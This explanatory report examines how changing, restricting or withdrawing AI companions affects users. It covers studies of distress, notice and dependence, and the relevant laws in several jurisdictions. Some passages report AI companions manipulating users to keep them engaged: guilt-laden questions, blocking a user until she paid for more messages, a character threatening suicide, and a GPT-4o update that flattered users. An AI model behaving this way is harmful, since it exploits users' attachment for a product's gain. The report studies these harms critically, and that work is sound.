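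The researchers fitted all 19 disruptions together, which pulls erratic estimates from individual forums towards the average. They also let *θ* and *ψ* vary with the four risks, to find out which kinds of disruption came with more distress.

### What rose, and by how much

The results for the labelled posts are changes in odds. For instance, the odds of suicidal expression are the number of posts that express suicidal thoughts divided by the number that don't. The table gives the immediate changes that Do and colleagues retained after statistical screening, with the range that has a 95 percent probability of containing each change, according to their model.

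| Kind of expression | Average rise in odds | Further difference with relational discontinuity | Further difference without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 10.1% (0.3 to 20.6) | none retained | none retained |
| Stress | 5.8% (0.2 to 11.9) | 12.3% (−1.3 to 28.0) | none retained |
| Suicidal expression | 11.5% (−1.2 to 25.3) | 45.6% (10.2 to 90.9) | none retained |
| Loneliness | none retained | 35.2% (2.7 to 77.4) | 49.2% (7.2 to 108.0) |
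| Depression | none retained | 9.7% (−0.6 to 20.5) | 7.7% (−3.2 to 19.2) |

An 11.5 percent rise in odds is smaller than it may sound. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 posts on a forum express suicidal thoughts and 980 don't. The odds are 20 ÷ 980, or 0.0204. Raising them by 11.5 percent gives 0.0228, which corresponds to about 22 posts in every 1,000.

Two more posts in a thousand could still matter a great deal, because each may come from someone in danger. Both could also come from one person who already felt suicidal and now writes more often. The study measures the forum as a whole, so it can't distinguish mild distress among many users from severe distress among a few.

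The larger figures compare disruptions with and without a given risk. The 45.6 percent is therefore the difference between disruptions with and without relational discontinuity, not the rise in suicidal expression whenever a relationship was interrupted. If the 19 disruptions had the same mix of risks as all 30, the model implies that suicidal expression rose about 23 percent after disruptions with relational discontinuity and fell about 15 percent after the others. Nearly half of the difference would then come from forums where suicidal language became less common.

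That fall in the share of suicidal posts doesn't have to mean that anyone felt better. Suppose a forum gets 1,000 posts a day, 20 of them suicidal. After an annoying update, complaints about bad writing bring the total to 2,000, of which 34 are suicidal. The share has dropped from 2 percent to 1.7 percent, even though the number of suicidal posts has risen. Posting has surged like this before, roughly quadrupling on Replika's forums after the 2023 update.

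The grief scores are also hard to interpret. Users' language became more emotionally aroused after the average disruption, by about a quarter of its usual variation. Relational discontinuity was associated with still more arousal and with more positive wording. People saying goodbye often write about love and gratitude, so positive wording isn't good evidence that users were coping well.

### How far to trust the figures

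Do and colleagues used the model to estimate 70 effects and retained 22, chosen so that no more than about 5 percent, or roughly one, should point in the wrong direction. This is a reasonable way to look for patterns, but a weaker standard than requiring each effect's range to exclude zero. Fifteen of the 22 ranges include zero, among them the one for the average rise in suicidal expression. The evidence is stronger for the differences in loneliness and for the difference in suicidal expression with relational discontinuity.

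The sample also leans towards changes that users had complained about, so an ordinary update probably causes less distress than the average suggests.

The classifiers also label language, which is not the same as diagnosing people. In earlier tests they were right about 90 percent of the time. If they were that accurate on both suicidal and non-suicidal posts, then on a forum where 20 in 1,000 posts were truly suicidal, they would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag 98 others. A modest change in what people wrote about could then change the number of flagged posts even if the number of suicidal posts stayed the same.

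When a company withdraws an AI companion, users write that the company has killed their companion or that they can't live without her. Software trained on posts from a suicide-support forum could mistake some of this for suicidal thinking. The error would be largest after disruptions that ended relationships, so it could inflate the study's most alarming contrast. Reading a few hundred flagged posts from before and after a withdrawal would show how often the software makes this mistake.

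Providers also change their products repeatedly. OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025 and began testing safety routing in September, so a 90-day baseline for the second change would include the first. If users were already upset during that baseline, the statistical model would underestimate how much distress the second change added.

### Why this says little about model swaps

Only four of the 30 disruptions changed the model behind a companion that stayed available. Do and colleagues coded three of the four, including Character.AI's PipSqueak 2, as low in relational discontinuity because users could still do the same things with the companion. They counted the removal of GPT-4o as a withdrawal, although for a persona that continued on GPT-5 it was a change of model.

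Their definition leaves out much of what users complain about after a swap. PipSqueak 2 removed no features, but its users objected to how every character now talked, and changes of manner are the main reason people decide a companion is no longer the same. If a swap turned Mira from teasing to polite, Dana would still have their chats, Mira's memory file and Mira's voice, so the swap would probably count as low in relational discontinuity too.

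The study therefore doesn't show that model swaps are harmless, even though disruptions coded low came with less distress. It included only three or four swaps, too few to show whether they cause harm. It is better evidence about withdrawals and restrictions, which make up most of the sample.

### Soulmate's last week

Soulmate was a companion app with a few thousand active users, many of whom had left Replika when it removed erotic roleplay. In September 2023 its owner sold the company, and users learned that the app would shut down in about a week. Al-Sibai reports in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI “Soulmate” App Suddenly Shuts Down* that people posted memorials to their companions and commissioned portraits of them.

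Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, saw users discussing the closure and got ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours. For *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), she asked 58 users open-ended questions in the days before and after the shutdown. Most described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* (2025) reports that participants knew the companion wasn't a real person but told Banks that their feelings about the connection were real.

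The week gave people time to act. Most of the users Banks studied saved their companion's persona so they could recreate it on another platform, and many worked with the companion to decide what to do. Mike Hepp, a user Al-Sibai describes, questioned his companion Sam and used her answers to build a version of her in another app, Kindroid. He wrote a backstory in which a hurricane had destroyed Soulmate's offices and he had gone looking for her. He felt she had "picked up where we left off".

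Hilary Coyote made a different choice. She asked her companion, Allur, whether she should copy him to another app, and the chatbot told her not to. She held a mourning ritual the day before the shutdown and set up a support group on Zoom. She had cried all night when she heard the news, so a warning can be useful without preventing grief.

Everyone in the study had a week's notice before losing Soulmate, so the study can't show whether the notice reduced anyone's distress. Volunteers from a user forum were also likely to be strongly attached, although Syracuse University reports that a few were only disappointed. Do and colleagues coded Soulmate as having given notice but no support. Hepp and Coyote had to make their own arrangements, which may suit a confident user much better than an isolated one.

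### Moxie and the parents

Moxie was a $799 robot for children aged five to ten, including neurodivergent children, that used an AI model to talk with them about their lives. Its maker, Embodied, ran out of money in 2024 after a funding round collapsed. The news site Aftermath reported that the company told owners the robots would probably stop working within days and that there would be no refunds. The company included a letter to help parents explain this to their children. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* describes videos of confused, crying children saying goodbye.

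Embodied later offered OpenMoxie, a way for owners to keep the robot's basic functions running without the company's servers. Do and colleagues therefore coded Moxie as a case with both notice and support. But *Rip Moxie* (Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues, 2026), which examined the company's messages and owners' reactions, found that the company had missed important chances to prepare families and had left parents to handle the technical problems, the explanations and their children's feelings.

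Both judgements can be right. A few days' warning counts as notice, and OpenMoxie counts as support, at least for parents who can set it up. But treating Moxie as a well-supported ending could understate how much notice and support help when a provider does them properly.

Children also depend on adults to pass a warning on. A parent who hears that the robot may stop working within days has to decide whether to tell a six-year-old at once or wait, without knowing the exact day. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, surveyed 72 people in the United States about the shutdown and found that they divided responsibility among the company, parents, developers and government. The answers varied with respondents' politics and whether they had children. The survey didn't measure what helped the children.

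The Reddit analysis found no clear difference for vulnerable groups. This is weak reassurance about children, because young children who miss Moxie don't post on Reddit.

### An experiment on advance warning

In *No Time to Say Goodbye*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether advance notice makes losing an AI companion easier. Twenty-six people interacted with a companion in an immersive setting, and it then either stopped suddenly or ended after advance notice. People who got notice reported a smaller sense of loss, with the biggest difference in sadness.

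Notice had a large effect, accounting for about a quarter of the variation in people's sense of loss after statistical adjustment. If notice had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance in only about one in 90 such experiments. The result supports the simplest form of the claim that users are owed a warning.

Kim and colleagues also report that notice most helped the people with the strongest parasocial feelings towards the companion, lowering their sense of loss by 1.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.81 for the others. But if the 26 participants were spread evenly, each of the four groups had only six or seven people. Each estimate would then have a margin of error of more than one standard deviation, so the difference between them could easily be chance. Because the sample is so small, the study's failure to find commercial harm from giving notice is also weak evidence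 that there is none.

The bigger limitation is that the participants knew the companion only through the experiment. Someone who has talked to a companion every night for two years has far more to lose, and can also use a warning in many more ways, such as saving chats or telling a friend. They may also spend the notice period dreading the end, which a short experiment can't capture.

### Why warning helped in one study but not the other

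In the Reddit analysis, the immediate rise in any kind of distress was not clearly smaller when a disruption came with adequate notice. This conflicts with the experiment less than it seems to, because the two studies measured different things.

Kim and colleagues controlled who got a warning, but for the Reddit users, the providers decided. The providers warned users before some of the withdrawals but not before any of the restrictions on conversation. If providers tend to warn people about the most serious changes, warned users will be more upset than others for reasons unrelated to the warning. The statistical model adjusts for relational discontinuity only as a yes-or-no code, so losing a companion forever counts the same as losing romantic conversation.

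Timing is also a problem, because Do and colleagues gave each disruption one start date and didn't model the announcement separately. Suppose a provider announces on the 1st that a companion will close on the 15th, and loneliness on its forum rises from 5 to 7 percent of posts that day and stays there. If the model's start date is the 15th, the distress is already in the baseline and the closure appears to have had almost no effect. If the start date is the 1st, the model measures the shock of the news, which a warning can't prevent because it is how users learn of the closure.

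A warning could also make some grief come earlier without reducing the total. For example, one user might score 0 out of 100 for distress before a sudden closure and 60 in the two weeks after it. Another, who has two weeks' warning, might score 30 before the closure and 30 after it. A researcher who measured distress only after the closure would conclude that the warning had halved it, although both users' scores add up to 60. But the second user might still be better off if the extra time let her say goodbye and avoid a crisis.

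With only 19 disruptions, the Reddit study could also have missed a real benefit. It did find one delayed association. The odds of depressive language grew about 1.4 percent a day faster after disruptions without adequate notice than after those with it, which would make the odds about a fifth higher after two weeks. The range for this effect includes zero, so it is weak evidence at most.

The evidence for practical support is somewhat better, because disruptions without it came with markedly more loneliness. But providers offered support in only eight of the 30 disruptions, and it ranged from chat exports to a way of running a robot at home, so the study can't show which kind works. Providers that offered support may also have treated their users better in other ways.

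Notice and support are hard to separate. A user can't export her chats after the service has closed, and a warning is of limited use if she can't save anything. A provider planning a change has good reason to give both, even though nobody has shown how much each reduces harm.

### How long the distress lasts

Some of the distress on the forums faded within the two weeks that Do and colleagues followed. At the rate it was shrinking, the average rise in stress would have disappeared in about 15 days, just after the data ended. The extra loneliness among users without support would have disappeared in about ten days. They found no clear decline in suicidal expression.

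Grief can fade from a forum because the grieving users have left. When Soulmate closed, many users moved to other apps, and someone who moved to Kindroid may grieve on Kindroid's forum instead. Others may stop posting. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to tell whether they had recovered or only left the forum.

*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports that the share of negative posts stayed higher for close to a month after Replika removed erotic roleplay. De Freitas and colleagues stopped collecting posts in February, less than a month after the Italian order that prompted the change, so the figure is better read as how long they looked than as how long the distress lasted. Negative posts also include anger at the company, which can outlast sadness about a companion.

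There is very little evidence about what happens after the first month. Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026) screened 977 records for *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* and found only 14 studies that met their criteria. Half were purely qualitative, and the reports of anxiety or withdrawal were mostly users' own accounts, not clinical diagnoses. Some users in these studies gradually regained control of their time and spent more of it with other people, while others remained anxious or withdrawn, with their grief unresolved.

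The long follow-up studies are very small. One study in the review followed 25 Replika users over time and found that updates and glitches could damage their trust. For *Tinged with Heartbreak*, Hollis (2026) corresponded from May to October 2025 with a single user, an autistic businesswoman who lost her Replika companion to a faulty update. Studies this small can show what a loss was like for someone, but not how many people recover.

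How the distress develops may also depend on what kind it is. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, which discusses AI tools for mental health, distinguishes grief at losing a source of support from symptoms that resemble withdrawal from an addiction. Saved chats may comfort a grieving user but tempt someone who chats compulsively. The paper also notes that distress may be an expected response to losing support suddenly. It would be a mistake to treat every distressed user as ill or to ignore the few who are at serious risk.

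The harm could also depend on how final the loss seems. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, users who thought a companion might be recoverable often kept trying to restore it. A study of two weeks of forum posts could miss most of these users' distress, because each new update gives them another reason to hope.

### Comparisons that could settle it

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice in August 2025 and again, after about two weeks' notice, in February 2026. Comparing users' distress over the two removals would be a start on testing whether notice reduces harm. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed what people discussed and demanded in posts from both periods, but did not measure their distress. Measuring it in the same posts would be easy enough, but the comparison would be rough because the people protesting in February had already lost the model once and got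 it back.

China provides a better comparison. On 15 July 2026, when new rules took effect, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao both scrapped their companion features. The Chinese news site Sixth Tone reports that Qwen shut its companions down immediately, while Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, before deleting them on 15 October. The date and the reason were the same, so a difference in users' distress would be easier to attribute to Doubao's help.

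Researchers would need to follow both groups well past October, in case the grace period only postponed the loss. They would also need to check how many characters users managed to move, since the two apps' servers aren't connected. And because Doubao gave people both extra time and another app to move to, researchers couldn't tell from the comparison which of them helped.

A randomised trial could measure how much harm a change does and test whether notice and support reduce it. Suppose a provider has to retire a model anyway and recruits adult users who agree to take part in a study of how it handles updates. One group could get two days' notice, a second 30 days' notice, and a third 30 days' notice plus a chat export and a chance to try the old and new models side by side. All three would lose the old model on the same day. A fourth group would keep it for another six months, to show how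 people fare when nothing changes.

Independent researchers should run the surveys, starting before anyone hears about the retirement and continuing for six months after it. They would use established questionnaires for grief, depression and loneliness, and ask how much time people spend with others. Adding up distress over the whole period would show whether notice reduces it or only makes it come earlier. The trial would also need clinicians on call and a rule for stopping early, since some participants could become seriously unwell.

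The trial would have to be large. Detecting a modest benefit of a fifth of a standard deviation takes about 400 people per group, and detecting a rise in suicidal thoughts from 2.0 to 2.2 percent of users takes about 80,000 per group. Only a provider with millions of users could run such a trial, and it would need to publish the results even if they showed that its updates were hurting people.

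## Does keeping the old model protect users or deepen dependence?

Legacy access, which keeps an old model available after its successor comes out, spares attached users a loss. But if the model's warmth or flattery made some of them dependent, legacy access also keeps exposing them to those traits. Both effects could occur at once in different people.

Whether protecting users or avoiding deeper dependence matters more depends partly on whether warm chatbots make people dependent or dependent people seek out warm chatbots, and on whether losing a chatbot makes anyone less dependent. Randomised trials have begun to show how a chatbot's warmth affects users, but hardly anyone has studied how dependence changes after people lose a chatbot.

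### What a warmer chatbot does to people

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that best isolates the effect of a chatbot's manner. The researchers found a direction in the internal calculations of Llama-3.1-70B, a model with downloadable weights, that corresponds to relationship-seeking behavior, such as joking, claiming feelings and showing personal interest in the user. Adding this "steering vector" makes replies warmer and subtracting it makes them colder, so they could set the model's warmth at five levels.

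They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these levels and asked them to chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. The first four outcomes use scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found the AI | 7.4 points higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
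| Reliance, such as acting on its advice | 2.7 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
| Emotional health after four weeks | No detectable difference |
| Social health after four weeks | No detectable difference |

People were randomly assigned to warm or cold versions, so earlier loneliness can't easily explain these differences. The appeal of the warm versions also faded as attachment grew. People rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Sadness at parting rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warm ones.

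Kirk and colleagues classified 23 percent of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, which they see as a sign that dependency is forming. They estimate that one more person joins this group for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one. For people who discuss emotional topics with a warm version, the estimate is one in 11.

This is much milder than dependence that crowds out the rest of someone's life. Small shifts in a few ratings are apparently enough to place a person in the group, and ten minutes of chat a day leaves plenty of time for friends and sleep. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI. Still, the trial is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can create attachment in ordinary adults without lasting benefit to them.

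*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of GPT-4o, which users later campaigned to keep. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, by text or with one of two voices. Some discussed personal topics, some impersonal ones, and the rest whatever they liked. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user almost 28.

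In one trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable than their starting scores predicted. But participants chose how long to chat, so a bad month may have made some people both use ChatGPT more and feel lonelier. The trial's pre-registered questions, described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), were about voice and topic, not time spent chatting.

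At equal usage, people whose chatbot spoke in an expressive voice became less dependent than people who typed, so a more human-sounding chatbot doesn't always create more dependence. But the voice also led people to chat for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, and adjusting for usage leaves out any harm caused by that extra time. Because every participant used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether GPT-4o left people lonelier than they would have been without a chatbot.

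*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who used a companion chatbot with people who played word games. After three weeks of at least ten minutes a day, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, and their social health was similar. The companion users had reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one week and after two.

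Another trial, by Jiang and colleagues, seems to point the other way for some groups. Chen and Hiniker (2026) report in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* that the trial found investing in a relationship with an AI companion took time and energy away from these groups' relationships with people.

### Why surveys of companion users can mislead

Studies of people who already use companions often have more worrying results than the trials. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that, among Character.AI users, more intensive chatbot use was generally associated with higher well-being, but people who used chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used them intensively. Chatbot companionship also didn't appear to make up for having a small social network. These are associations, and unhappy people may be more likely to want a companion.

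*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice and found that sustained AI companionship predicted less interaction with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. Surveying users twice helps establish what came first, but a divorce or a move to a new city could cause both the sustained companionship and the reduced interaction.

A provider that surveyed the people still using an old model would face a similar problem. Suppose 1,000 people keep legacy access and 200 of them are dependent on their companions. Each month, 2 percent of the dependent users and 10 percent of the others leave. After a year, about 157 dependent users and 226 others remain. The dependent share has risen from 20 to 41 percent, although nobody has become more dependent.

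The provider could easily blame legacy access for that rise. It would also have a real problem, because the users still on the model when it shut down would likely be the most upset by the shutdown.

### How a bond becomes dependence on one company

A user can be attached to a companion without being tied to the company behind it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* attributes the link between attachment and being tied to the company to the company's control over the companion. A teenager who wants to continue the relationship may have to keep paying and accept whatever changes the company makes. The paper draws on 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that software classified as relevant to teenagers. The researchers searched for posts about problems such as distress and overuse, so the collection can't show how common it is for teenagers to be tied to a company in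 this way.

Users' shared history with a companion is particularly hard to move to another platform. *Engagement-Optimized Care* describes a man who lost his GPT-4o companion, tried to recreate her elsewhere, and got what he called "a xerox of a Xerox". Each month of conversation adds to what a user would lose by leaving. Keeping the old model available without a usable way to export that history can therefore tie users more closely to the company, even if their feelings for the companion stay the same.

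Some companions also produce messages that make it harder to leave. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people aged 18 to 26 who had dated an AI companion, 13 of whom shared some or all of their chats. The companions ended nearly every reply with a question, and some kept asking for reassurance. When one student said he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to her once his life got better. One woman's companion would block her after an argument, and winning him back used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more.

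Chen and Hiniker call these *relationship-based deceptive patterns*, meaning features that serve the product by exploiting people's impulse to look after a relationship. In the clearest example, a woman tried to break up with her companion and received a message in which he threatened to kill himself. But another user had created that character, basing him on a possessive figure from a book. The interviews are better evidence of how such messages affect people than of what the companies intended.

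A provider can remove many of these features without retiring the model, because notifications, message limits and prices aren't part of its weights. The habit of ending with a question may come from training, but standing instructions can discourage it. So a provider could keep the old companion's humour and stop it from pleading with users to stay, although some users would probably object to that change too.

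### Does losing a companion make people less dependent?

None of these studies measured dependence before and after a provider changed or withdrew a companion. The closest evidence comes from people who left by choice. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), Chen and Hiniker report that seven of the same 16 young adults had broken up with their companions and five of them went back. One woman couldn't stay broken up for even a few days and compared the relationship to taking drugs. A man returned after about a year because he was lonely.

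Those who drifted away often did so because their lives had changed. An 18-year-old no longer needed his companion once his exams were over. A woman who had turned to a chatbot after a breakup deleted the app about two months later, when she was spending more time with friends. Sixteen people are too few to establish a general pattern, but these accounts suggest that people rely less on a chatbot when they no longer need the support, and withdrawing a model doesn't remove that need.

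A technical failure weakened one 22-year-old man's bond with his AI companion. The companion kept losing track of earlier conversations, so after an argument with his mother he couldn't be bothered to explain everything again. A questionnaire might record as progress that he relied on it less, but he had said there were family matters he couldn't discuss with his friends, so he now had nobody to tell.

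After the Chinese withdrawals of July 2026, some users whose posts Yuan and colleagues studied uninstalled apps or cancelled subscriptions. One said goodbye and resolved to rely on themselves. Others kept their old accounts in case the companion came back. One user hoped that learning technical skills and having more money would help keep a companion available. The withdrawal may have led that user to put more effort into the relationship.

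People may also form a similar bond with a replacement quickly. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), Hwang, Li and colleagues had 110 companion users talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, participants' perceptions of the chatbot began to converge with those of their own companions. The participants still had their companions, and perceiving two chatbots similarly doesn't mean depending on both. But the finding makes it plausible that someone who loses a companion will take the same habits to the next one.

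Users who lose a companion may move to a less safe service. One of the young men Chen and Hiniker interviewed was drawn to particular apps because they allowed more explicit images, so some users look for looser rules. None of these studies measured how many people moved to a service with weaker safeguards after losing a companion.

A randomised trial of notice periods could also show whether removing the old model reduces dependence, if one group kept it for another six months. Researchers would need to track participants' use of every AI companion, because if they counted only use of the provider's own app, removal would appear to reduce dependence even if everyone had moved to a competitor.

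### When attachment helps

Defenders of AI companions reply that attachment isn't an illness and that some people are better off with it. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a week-long experiment, people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot. On four of the seven days, they were also significantly less lonely than a control group.

Most participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* thought their companions had helped them. One woman called the relationship "a trial run" for relationships with people, and said her companion's pep talks had helped her make friends at college. Another took her medication more regularly. An autistic man who saw a therapist twice a week used his companions to calm down between appointments.

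People may be poor judges of these benefits. One participant was pleased that his companion had helped him stop his medication and his therapy, which a doctor might consider dangerous. Kirk and colleagues found that a warm AI improved people's mood after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month and their health didn't improve. The study's participants were ordinary adults, though, and the average could hide a benefit for lonely people who had chosen a companion.

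Dependence is better judged by what a user gives up for the companion than by how strongly they feel about it. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that she had skipped classes and stopped studying for exams to chat. She had a problem that a different model might not have solved.

Whether keeping the old model protects users also depends on what other support they can get. *Engagement-Optimized Care* followed 18 American adults who used chatbots for emotional support, one of whom couldn't afford $200 for therapy. That person still couldn't afford therapy if the chatbot were taken away.

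### Five ways to handle an old model

No trial has compared the main options, so the table combines the available evidence with some inference.

| Option | Loss | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden removal | Immediate, with no time to prepare | Ends for the old model, but users may move or rebuild |
| Dated removal | Comes later, with time to prepare | Continues until the date, then as for sudden removal |
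| Legacy access for existing users only | Postponed, or avoided while access lasts | Continues for them, but the model attracts no new users |
| Gradual change in manner | Spread out, and some users may not notice | May fall if the companion becomes cooler, but could rise first |
| Release for private use | Avoided by those who can run the model | Reliance on the company can end while reliance on the companion continues |

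Suddenly removing a model makes sense when it is doing urgent harm. Sudden removal has little support as a treatment for dependence, since people who leave AI companions often return and a forced ending gives them nothing to replace the companion.

The end of Kirk's trial resembled a dated removal, because participants knew they would lose the AI after four weeks. When they could spend extra time on a goodbye, 44 percent did, and they were much sadder about parting than those who didn't. Many people evidently wanted the chance to say goodbye, though this doesn't show that doing so reduced their sadness. A dated removal gives users that chance and leaves time to arrange other support.

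Limiting legacy access to existing users protects people who are already attached without exposing anyone new to the model. This seems the best default for a model that poses no urgent danger, provided the company announces an end date at the start. Before that date, it could turn off notifications that draw people back, let users export their data and let them try the successor. Nobody knows how long legacy access should last. For someone whose companion is already interfering with school or work, a daily time limit and help from a person would probably do more good than another six months of unlimited access.

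A gradual change in manner is harder to judge. Users might get used to a cooler companion, since people in Kirk's trial slowly grew to like the cold versions, though those participants had never known a warmer one. Attachment in the trial peaked halfway between the model's normal manner and the warmest version, so toning down an excessively affectionate companion could make people more attached before it made them less so.

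Users can also resist such a change. When one young woman's companion gently told her to love someone in the real world, she pleaded with him for three or four days until he agreed to be with her. Even if it has good reasons, a provider that gradually makes a companion less warm without telling its users is keeping a secret from them.

Releasing the old model for private use would free some people from the company's subscriptions and updates, but others couldn't use it. One Chinese user who was advised to rebuild a companion locally replied that they had no computer. Another user, who ran one at home, complained that it rarely sent messages first. That may disappoint someone who misses morning greetings, but it also removes one thing that keeps people coming back. The greatest drawback is that a release is permanent. A provider can end legacy access if it discovers that a model encourages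 delusions, but it can't recall weights people have downloaded.

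## What law and company practice now require of providers

A provider that keeps an old model available usually does so by choice. Laws written for AI companions deal mainly with suicide, minors and addiction, and contain little about changing or ending a companion. A rule in a 2019 European consumer directive comes closest to covering a model swap, though the directive doesn't mention chatbots.

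### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee bill analysis. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that customer-service and technical-support bots are exempt. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it may well cover ChatGPT as well as apps sold as companions. Boles cites a poll in which 27 percent of Americans used chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice or social connection.

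Since January 2026, SB 243 has required operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell people they are talking to an AI if they could reasonably think otherwise. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a similar protocol. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) also requires operators to remind users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that.

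Neither law covers a model swap or a withdrawal. Mira's provider would have to keep reminding Dana that Mira isn't human, but it wouldn't have to tell her that a different model took over on Tuesday. The laws affect swaps indirectly, because the suicide protocol has to work with the new model too. A provider that swapped models without checking this would risk breaking both.

State officials have asked for more. According to the State of Connecticut, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to companies including OpenAI, Luka and Anthropic to demand safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings. The letter has no legal force of its own. A recall procedure is a plan for withdrawing a faulty product quickly, so this demand fits better with the view that providers must be free to change a model than with the view that users are owed continuity.

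### Italy and Replika

Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million for data protection violations, not for how it treated users who lost their companions. The authority found that before February 2023 Luka hadn't identified a legal basis for using people's data. Luka also had no age checks, although it claimed to exclude minors, according to a summary by Moldova's National Center for Personal Data Protection. The checks it added later still had faults. The European Data Protection Board reports that the authority also ordered Luka to make its data processing comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

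None of these violations involved a model swap or a withdrawal, but a data protection authority can cause either. An order to stop processing people's data amounts to an order to stop serving them, and Luka responded to the one it received in 2023 by restricting companions worldwide. When it announced the fine, the Italian authority said it had opened a new inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind Replika. If the authority found the training unlawful, Luka might have to retrain or replace the model, and users would then face a swap the company hadn't chosen.

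### China's rules and the July closures

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes the earlier draft as aimed at addiction and other psychological harms. The final rules require a provider to complete a safety assessment and report to the provincial authorities before launching a service. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the provider must repeat both steps when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

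These rules come closer to covering swaps and withdrawals than the American ones. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reports that providers must define security requirements for every stage of a service, including upgrades and termination. But an upgrade could meet every security requirement and still change how all the companions talk. The December 2025 draft also asked providers to take companion functions offline properly, for instance by giving advance notice and making a public statement.

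The rules set conditions for companion services rather than banning them, so the July closures were at least partly business decisions. Singer and Sheehan had warned that the draft could make compliance a significant burden, which may have made companions less attractive to large platforms. But the rules alone can't explain why Qwen shut its companions down immediately when Doubao, facing the same date, gave users three months.

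GMT8 Press also reports that providers must not share users' interaction data with third parties. This protects what users confide, but it could make it harder for a closing service to transfer its companions to another company. Users might then have to move their companions themselves.

### European consumer and data rights

The EU's Digital Content Directive covers subscriptions to apps and online services, along with many free services that collect personal data. Under Article 19, a provider can make changes beyond those needed to keep the service as the contract requires only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason, consumers pay nothing extra, and the provider tells them clearly. If a change harms their use of the service in more than a minor way, consumers are also entitled to reasonable advance notice and can cancel free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change,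 whichever is later.

Suppose Dana lives in Lyon and pays for Mira by the year. On 10 February the provider emails her that it will replace the model on 1 March. If the new Mira is much worse, Dana can cancel until 31 March and get a refund for the unused months.

Article 19 therefore covers a model swap, but only if the harm is more than minor. The directive's preamble calls for judging the harm objectively, based on the service's purpose and the features normal for its type. Replika is sold as a lifelong partner, and a warm, familiar manner is much of the purpose of such an app, so its users would probably have a stronger case than someone who built a companion on ChatGPT.

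Dana can cancel, but she can't demand the old Mira back. She loses the right to cancel if the provider lets her keep the unmodified service at no extra cost. The directive gives providers a reason to offer legacy access but doesn't require it. The paid Legacy Tier that GPT-4o campaigners proposed wouldn't remove the right to cancel, because users would have to pay extra for it.

An urgent repair may fall outside Article 19. When OpenAI withdrew the update that made GPT-4o flatter users in April 2025, it could have argued that it was only restoring the service people had signed up for.

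If a provider closes a service completely, as Soulmate's owner did, an older directive on unfair contract terms is more relevant. Under that directive, a term may be unfair if it lets a company end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, except on serious grounds. Courts have to decide how much notice is reasonable.

The GDPR adds a right to *data portability*. Users can get the personal data they have provided in a format that other software can read, if the company processes it by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract. This right would cover Dana's own messages, but probably not a note that the model wrote about her, such as "Dana changes the subject when she is worried about Jo", because European guidance excludes conclusions that a company has drawn from the data. She could still ask for a copy of the note under her separate right of access, but it might not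 come in a format that another app could import.

Data portability helps users prepare for a model being replaced or withdrawn, but it doesn't specifically cover either event or entitle anyone to the model itself. The EU's AI Act requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, but it doesn't require them to disclose which model it is.

### What companies offer

Companies make firmer promises about notice to developers than to people with AI companions. OpenAI normally promises developers six months' notice, though it didn't give that much for GPT-4o's last main versions, and Anthropic promises them at least 60 days in its documentation. In ChatGPT, OpenAI has set the period case by case, from no notice to 90 days, so people with companions there couldn't have predicted how much warning the next change would bring.

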